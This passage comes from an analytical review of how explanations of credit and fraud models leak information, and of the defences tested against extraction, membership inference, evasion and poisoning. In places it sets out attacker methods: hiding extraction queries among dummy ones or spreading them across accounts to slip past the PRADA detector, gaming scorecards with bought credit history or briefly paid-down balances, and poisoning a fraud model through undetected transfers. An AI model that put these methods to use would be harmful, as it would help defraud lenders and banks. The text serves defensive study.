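An explanation can also be true but unusually narrow. The invented lender approves anyone with at least 5 years of history and at most 30% utilisation. It declines an applicant with 6 years of history, 45% utilisation and 2 recent applications because her utilisation is above 30%. If it quoted that rule, an attacker would know that it declines everyone above 30%. It could instead write "utilisation above 30%, less than 8 years of history and at least 2 recent applications". The lender declines everyone who fits this description, but far fewer people fit it.

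In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) describe Faithful Defense, a method they designed for models made of if-then rules. The method starts from the rule that caused the refusal and adds a limited number of conditions that are true of the applicant, chosen so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's data as possible. If a later applicant fits an explanation that the lender has already given, the lender repeats that explanation and reveals nothing new.

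Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets of 480 to 10,459 applications. The attacker had 2,000 queries, knew how each input was distributed, and received explanations only for refusals, as real applicants do. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copies of the model were usually less faithful with this method than when the lender gave the bare rule or added random conditions to it. In some tests, they were about as faithful as copies made without any explanation, so the explanations added almost no leakage. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset.

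One of the attacks imitated AUTOLYCUS by moving inputs just past the limits stated in the explanation. Faithful Defense sometimes did as well as LIME or better against this attack for the first 1,000 queries, and slightly worse after that. Its explanations are always true, so the attacker could build them into her copy of the model, whereas LIME's rules also wrongly covered between 3% and 20% of approved applicants.

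These attackers used the answers only as training data. An attacker who knew about the extra conditions could check them one at a time. For example, they could resubmit the same applicant with 12 years of history, and another refusal would show that the short history wasn't needed to explain the first one. This takes only a few queries per explanation on a prediction service, though a real applicant can't do it.

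The protection misleads the applicant by citing factors that didn't affect the decision. She may wait a year for her recent applications to drop off her file and then be refused again. Zhong and colleagues reply that a lender could split one rule into several narrower ones that produce identical decisions, then quote the one that applies. The logic is sound, but their example adds the applicant's age to a rule about income, and anyone who received that letter would reasonably suspect age discrimination. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the American requirement to give the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A standard decline letter that lists only "card utilisation" reveals less about the threshold and doesn't mislead the applicant.

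### Query budgets and unusual queries

A prediction service can limit the number of queries instead of changing the explanation. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that attacks that use explanations generally need fewer queries, which weakens this defence. For example, a limit of 500 queries per customer would interrupt an AUTOLYCUS attack planned for 1,000, but it would not stop the counterfactual attack on credit card data, which needed only 100.

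*PRADA* (2018) proposes also monitoring the pattern of queries. The system measures the distance between each new query and the customer's earlier ones, and raises an alarm when these distances don't follow a bell curve, as they are assumed to in ordinary use. In a test on a traffic-sign classifier, an attacker could avoid the alarm by hiding 6,680 attack queries among 41,160 dummy ones. At a dollar per query, avoiding the alarm would raise the attacker's bill from $6,680 to $47,840.

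Some newer attacks evade PRADA without dummy queries. In *ES Attack*, PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images of digits, and it responded too slowly to be practical for a commercial service. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA works against attacks that combine real starting records with altered versions of them, but misses attacks that draw their queries from another source. If so, it might catch AUTOLYCUS, which alters a few known records step by step, but miss a batch of invented but plausible borrowers. These tests all used images, so they are little guide to how often PRADA would flag a lender's genuine traffic.

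Even a better detector could miss some attacks. Aïvodji and colleagues observe that an attack with few queries can look like normal use. An attacker can also spread a larger attack across many accounts, and detectors of this kind usually judge each account separately. If 1,000 queries are divided among 50 accounts, each account sends only 20. A vendor that sells only to verified businesses could make this harder by grouping accounts by owner.

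Defences that flag suspicious queries can also flag honest customers. A lender that tests a new loan product on invented borrowers sends much the same queries as someone copying the model. A person who tries ten different incomes on a prequalification page may only be planning ahead.

### Access to stored explanations

Query limits don't help when someone steals explanations that a firm has already produced. Against such theft, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures: logins, access only for staff who need it, encryption, audit logs and limits on how long the firm keeps the files. These measures address the leaked case files and stolen logins that a card fraudster would need, but their review cites no experiment measuring how well they work.

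Such files can expose customers as well as the model. On the scorecard, anyone who knows that a year of history is worth 10 points and that the average applicant has 10 years can work out from a SHAP value of −40 that an applicant has 6 years. Oksuz and colleagues cite work in which Luo and colleagues reconstructed customers' private inputs from the Shapley reports of commercial prediction services. Removing the applicant's data from a report but leaving the SHAP values may therefore not anonymise it.

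Deleting old files limits what a thief can take, but it also destroys evidence. An applicant who complains a year later needs a record of why the lender declined her. Berg and colleagues needed one system's record of every attempt to show that loan officers were manipulating ratings. A firm could delete the SHAP values and recompute them on request, but it would have to keep and protect the applicant's data, the background data and the version of the model that made the decision.

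### Defences against membership inference

Some defences described as private protect the people in the training data, not the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. Explanations can help because models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones, and the attributions may show the difference. Preventing this attack doesn't stop attackers from copying or evading the model, since they can learn how it treats a payment without knowing whose payments it was trained on.

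In the master's dissertation *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (August 2026), Gul and Homayounvala tested a defence called DP-FedSHAP. They used 10,000 transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, half of them fraudulent. In a federated learning setup, three simulated banks each trained a boosted-tree model on their own share of the data, and a server combined the models without seeing the transactions. The defence shrinks each list of SHAP values to a maximum length, then adds random noise to every value.

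The attacker trained on 2,800 explanations, each labelled with whether the payment had been in the fraud model's training data. She then had to classify 1,200 other explanations the same way. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model and explanation | Attack accuracy | Ten most important inputs still in the top ten | Rank correlation with the original explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data, exact SHAP values | 61.67% | 100% | 1.000 |
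| Combined model of three banks, exact SHAP values | 51.58% | 100% | 0.980 |
| Combined model of three banks, noisy SHAP values | 49.75% | 80% | 0.793 |

Gul and Homayounvala conclude that the defence closes the leak while keeping explanations useful. But most of the fall from 61.67% came from switching to the combined model, which brought the attack's result down to 51.58%. The noise then lowered it only to 49.75%. With 1,200 test cases, a guesser's result has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the attack may have done no better than guessing on the combined model even before the noise was added.

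The 61.67% is also high because Gul and Homayounvala deliberately tuned the single model to overfit, so that it performed better on its training data than on new data. They did this because a well-regularised model would make the attack look weak. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it doesn't show how much a bank's normal model would leak. Training on only 8,000 of the dataset's 590,540 transactions probably made memorisation easier too. About 3.5% of transactions in the full dataset are fraudulent, and the dissertation doesn't test that proportion.

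The claimed privacy guarantee has a mathematical problem. The defence limits the L2 norm of each explanation, the square root of the sum of its squared values, to 0.8. It then adds Laplace noise, a standard kind of random noise, scaled to 0.8/ε with ε set at 1.2. The Laplace mechanism requires a scale based on L1 sensitivity, the largest possible sum of the absolute changes. For 40 inputs, two explanations that both respect the limit can differ by as much as

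$$2 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 10.1.$$

The noise is therefore almost 13 times too small for the stated guarantee. It gives a single explanation an ε of about 15, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 3 million, compared with about 3.3 for an ε of 1.2.

Even so, an analyst looking at a single alert would see mostly noise, because the noise on each input has a standard deviation of about 0.94, more than the maximum length of the whole explanation. The 80% overlap probably describes a ranking averaged over many payments, which cancels out most of the noise. An attacker with many reports could average them in the same way and still learn which inputs the model relies on.

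An average accuracy near 50% can also hide a serious leak affecting a few people. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, compared an older attack on an image classifier with their own. When each attack was allowed to mistake 1% of the other images for training images, the older one identified about 1% of the training images, which is no better than chance, and theirs identified 12%. The two attacks were much closer on an overall measure of accuracy. Training the classifier itself with differential privacy greatly reduced the leak. Gul and Homayounvala report only average accuracy, from a single run.

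### What a declined applicant still needs

To contest a decision, an applicant needs to know which of her data counted against her and what values the lender had for them. Suppose she has paid off her card, but the credit bureau still reports a balance of £4,500. She can see the mistake at once if the lender's letter lists "card utilisation: 45%", but has to work it out if the letter lists only "card utilisation". Her own figure doesn't reveal any weight or threshold, so the lender gives up very little secrecy by including it. Adding noise or conditions to the explanation harms her more than leaving out detail, because it can lead her to check the wrong entry.

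A rejected applicant who wants to qualify later needs to know which changes would get her approved. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Faithful Defense doesn't provide this advice. They argue that many inputs can't be changed, that the lender doesn't know how hard a change would be for the applicant, that such advice reveals a great deal about the model, and that the law requires explanations but not advice. The last argument is weaker in Europe, where the Court of Justice suggested that an explanation could consist of telling people how different data would have changed the result.

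A lender could limit the leak by giving each declined applicant one target, set a little beyond the true threshold, after checking her identity. It would also have to honour the target for a stated period, or the next retraining could make her effort worthless. Applicants saw none of these restricted explanations in the experiments, so it is untested whether they could use them to find an error or plan a second application.

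## Tests of defences that harden the model and check its inputs

A firm can also assume that attackers will learn its rule, and try to make that knowledge less useful. It can train the model on altered cases, watch for inputs that look altered, or check that the inputs are true. Researchers have tested the first two in simulations, but most of the evidence for the third comes from cases in which nobody checked the inputs.

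### Training on altered payments

In adversarial training, developers take a known fraud and search for a change that gets it past the current model. They add the changed version to the training data, still labelled as fraud, then retrain the model and attack it again. The aim is to find the model parameters θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{r' \in \Delta(r_i)} J\bigl(\theta,\, f(r'),\, y_i\bigr).$$

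Here rᵢ is a payment as submitted, Δ(rᵢ) is the set of versions an attacker could have submitted instead, yᵢ is the correct label, and J measures the model's error. The function f turns raw fields, such as the amount and time, into the model's inputs, many of which summarise earlier payments.

With images, f does almost nothing because the pixels are the model's inputs, but with payments, one raw change can alter several inputs. Suppose a card has made four payments of €50 today and a thief tries to spend €300. The model's inputs are an amount of €300, a daily total of €500, an average payment of €100 and a ratio of 3 between the amount and the average. If the thief tries €100 instead, these become €100, €300, €60 and about 1.7. Developers who lowered only the ratio would train the model on a payment that can't exist.

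*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that carries each change through to the aggregated inputs. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. The method recalculates totals and ratios exactly. A change to a payment's time is harder to carry through because it alters which earlier payments count, so the method estimates the effect. It looks up the typical value at the new hour for a busy merchant, and uses a second model to predict the new values for a single card.

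Melo and colleagues also gave each change a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts, though they call the values illustrative. On a scale where making every change adds up to 100, disguising the network connection counts for 3, changing the location for 4, the time for up to 18 and the amount for up to 26. A new card number counts for 33, and a completely different card for 49.

Tests of the method used boosted trees and about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The tests measured how well each model caught fraud while flagging at most 1% of genuine payments. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones reduced it to the level of guessing. The hardened models did much better under attack, but 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments.

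The attacker in this test could adapt to some extent, because Melo and colleagues searched for new attacks on each hardened model using its risk scores, which a real card thief doesn't see. But the attacker could make only the kinds of change the model had been trained against. Models trained against low-effort attacks also resisted such attacks best, so a bank has to guess how much effort fraudsters will make.

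How much adversarial training reduces a model's accuracy may depend on the data. Schwab and Kriebel (2026) studied models that predict default from the descriptions borrowers write for peer-to-peer loans. Rewording a description without changing its meaning could substantially change the prediction. Adversarial training made the models more robust without making their predictions worse.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, reports a smaller benefit from adversarial training for a neural network trained on credit data. The measure is ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Changing each input by at most a twentieth of its standard deviation lowered this from 0.735 to 0.658. After adversarial training, the same attack lowered it from 0.743 to 0.666. The hardened model scored slightly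 higher both with and without the attack, but the attack lowered its score by the same amount. Its predicted probabilities stayed closer to the actual default rates.

### SHAP values as an alarm

A lender could avoid some of the loss of accuracy on honest applications by using the hardened model only for suspicious ones. Straus, Andreev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining to defend*, tested this on neural networks for peer-to-peer lending. Their system uses SHAP values to spot applications that look altered and sends them to a more robust model. On unaltered data, the system's ROC AUC was 0.0541 higher than with adversarial training alone, so it ranked about 5 more of every 100 pairs of borrowers correctly. It was equally robust under attack.

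That is a large gain for a credit model if the switch also works against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker would look for a change that fools the ordinary model while keeping the SHAP values normal. Straus and colleagues report no test of this attack in their abstract.

In the invented scorecard, an attacker might succeed by buying an account and showing 14 years of credit history. The attacker gets a SHAP value of +40 for history, the same as someone with 14 genuine years. With a fixed model and background data, SHAP values depend only on the inputs, so they can help reveal an unusual combination of inputs but can't show whether an ordinary one is true.

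Baviskar proposes using shifts in SHAP values as an early warning of attacks. In the experiment, attacks changed the SHAP values, often before the model's accuracy had fallen much. This could be useful in lending, where defaults take months to appear. But Baviskar compared each case with its own altered copy, whereas a lender receives only the altered version. The lender would have to compare this month's applicants with last month's, and their SHAP values might also differ because of a recession or a new advertising campaign. Baviskar gives no alarm threshold or rate of false alarms. The attacker knew the model completely but didn't try to keep the SHAP values steady, so this alarm is also untested against an attacker who knows about it.

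Explanations are weak as the only way to detect attacks, because attackers can falsify them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists attacks that change a prediction while leaving its explanation almost the same.

### Frauds that enter the training data

If a fraudulent payment gets past the model and nobody reports it, the bank labels it genuine, and the retrained model learns to accept similar payments. This is a form of poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data.

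Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated an attack on a bank's fraud model using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. The attacker controls 30 customers' accounts and can see their past transfers. She picks amounts and times that suit each customer, tests the transfers on a surrogate model, and lowers the amount if the surrogate flags a transfer as fraud. After a transfer succeeds, she waits for the bank to retrain its model and then tries to steal more.

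To prepare for the attacker's first move, the bank takes random genuine transfers at each retraining and keeps their amounts and times, but changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection. If its model wrongly accepts an altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud and adds it to the training data.

The table gives the average amount stolen over two months, in thousands of euros. The attacker who knows everything has an exact copy of the bank's model, including the effects of the defence.

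| Bank's model | No defence, attacker doesn't know the system | No defence, attacker knows everything | Defence, attacker doesn't know the system | Defence, attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 187 | 424 | 1 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 294 | 4 | 89 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 920 | 25 | 247 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 673 | 63 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 502 | 114 | 326 |
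| Random forest with anomaly detector | 53 | 274 | 49 | 207 |

The defence reduced the value of knowing the system for all six models. With boosted trees, an attacker with full knowledge stole €237,000 more than an uninformed one before the defence and €101,000 more after it. But secrecy became more important in relative terms, because the informed attacker now stole 77 times as much as the uninformed one, compared with about twice as much before. The informed attacker was still almost never caught, but stole less because fewer transfers, or only smaller ones, could get through.

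An attacker with full knowledge of the model knows far more than any explanation would reveal. Paladini and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew only which inputs the model used and how often the bank retrained it. Without the defence, she stole more on average than the uninformed attacker from four of the six models and less from the other two. They conclude that this knowledge brought no consistent benefit, which is mildly reassuring about explanations that only name inputs. The random forest was an exception, because she stole more from it than the uninformed attacker did with every strategy.

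Two standard defences did not help consistently. Checking for unusual transfers failed because the frauds were designed to look normal. Ordinary adversarial training, which altered the neural network's inputs directly, probably failed because the altered inputs didn't resemble anything the attacker could submit.

The main drawback of the new defence was more false alarms. The original models flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers, and the defence raised the number of false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine transfers would then wrongly flag about 5,700 to 9,100. The artificial frauds look much like a customer paying someone new from a new phone, so recent customers, for whom every recipient is new, may get the most false alarms. Paladini and colleagues suggest building the artificial frauds only from customers with enough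 history, such as at least three transfers.

The simulation probably overstates the thefts, because only the bank's model could detect them. Real customers sometimes notice missing money, and their complaints correct the labels. A bank could also wait for customers to see their statements before it trains on their payments, though the simulation didn't test this. However, the informed attacker didn't change how she chose amounts and times, and Paladini and colleagues leave attacks designed around the defence to later research. The defence was also weaker once a first fraud had succeeded, because the model then adapted to the attacker's behaviour.

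### Verifying inputs

An applicant who learns that a higher income would win approval can't use a false figure if her employer has to confirm it. The evidence for such checks is indirect. Cartella and colleagues lowered one applicant's risk score below the cut-off by changing only the status of a checking account, which the bank holding the account could have looked up. Loan officers at the European bank could leave out debts without providing documents, and loans with reduced debts defaulted more often. Baviskar only assumed that attackers can't alter audited fields. None of these studies compared fraud with and without verification, so the size of the benefit is a matter of judgement.

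Checking the model's inputs takes staff time and delays honest applicants, and someone who is paid in cash or has recently moved to the country may have no documents that satisfy the lender. The lender could limit these problems by verifying only the inputs that would change the decision if they were false.

Identity checks make it harder to apply under many names, but they don't stop all account fraud. Paladini and colleagues describe one type in which malware redirects a transfer that a customer is making on her own device. The customer and the connection are both genuine, so the bank has to notice that the recipient is wrong.

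Verification also can't stop gaming that uses true facts. The cousin's loan really lowers the utilisation on the applicant's card statement, and a bought account adds years to her credit file.

### Inputs that are harder to fake or buy

The lender could respond to that kind of gaming by replacing current utilisation with the average over the past year. Paying off the card for one week would then lower the figure by less than 1 percentage point and add about 1.5 points to the score instead of 80. The field experiment in Kenya supports giving less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, but nobody there was borrowing money. Whether a yearly average would work for a lender is therefore a matter of judgement. It would also delay approval for people who have just paid off their debts honestly.

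Changing the weights also changes who gets credit. Suppose the lender halves the weight on utilisation because a cousin can help an applicant fake it, or drops credit history because people can buy it. In each case the lender keeps the cut-off at 520 and adjusts the constant so that the average applicant still scores 525.

| Scorecard | Newcomer: 2 years, 0% utilisation, no applications | Established borrower: 20 years, 45% utilisation, 1 application |
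|---|---|---|
| Original | 520, approved | 595, approved |
| Half the weight on utilisation | 490, declined | 610, approved |
| Credit history dropped | 600, approved | 495, declined |

Inputs that are hard to fake often take years to build up, so relying on them can shut out people with little credit history. Dropping history reverses the outcome in this example, and a lender would need repayment data to know which of the two borrowers is more likely to repay. No experiment has tested how lending changes when a lender drops inputs that people can buy, so the case for dropping them rests on judgement.

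### Staff entries and retraining

The case for limiting how often staff can re-enter an application also relies on judgement, because the bank in the loan-officer study didn't test a limit. A strict limit would block honest corrections. A lender could instead keep every version of the application, since the first rating predicted default in that study, and have a second person review any application that passes only after several changes.

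Tests of frequent retraining have been discouraging. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall between retraining weekly and every two weeks. In one case, an attacker who knew everything about the neural network stole much more when the bank retrained weekly (€729,000 to €914,000) than when it retrained every two weeks (€461,000 to €555,000).
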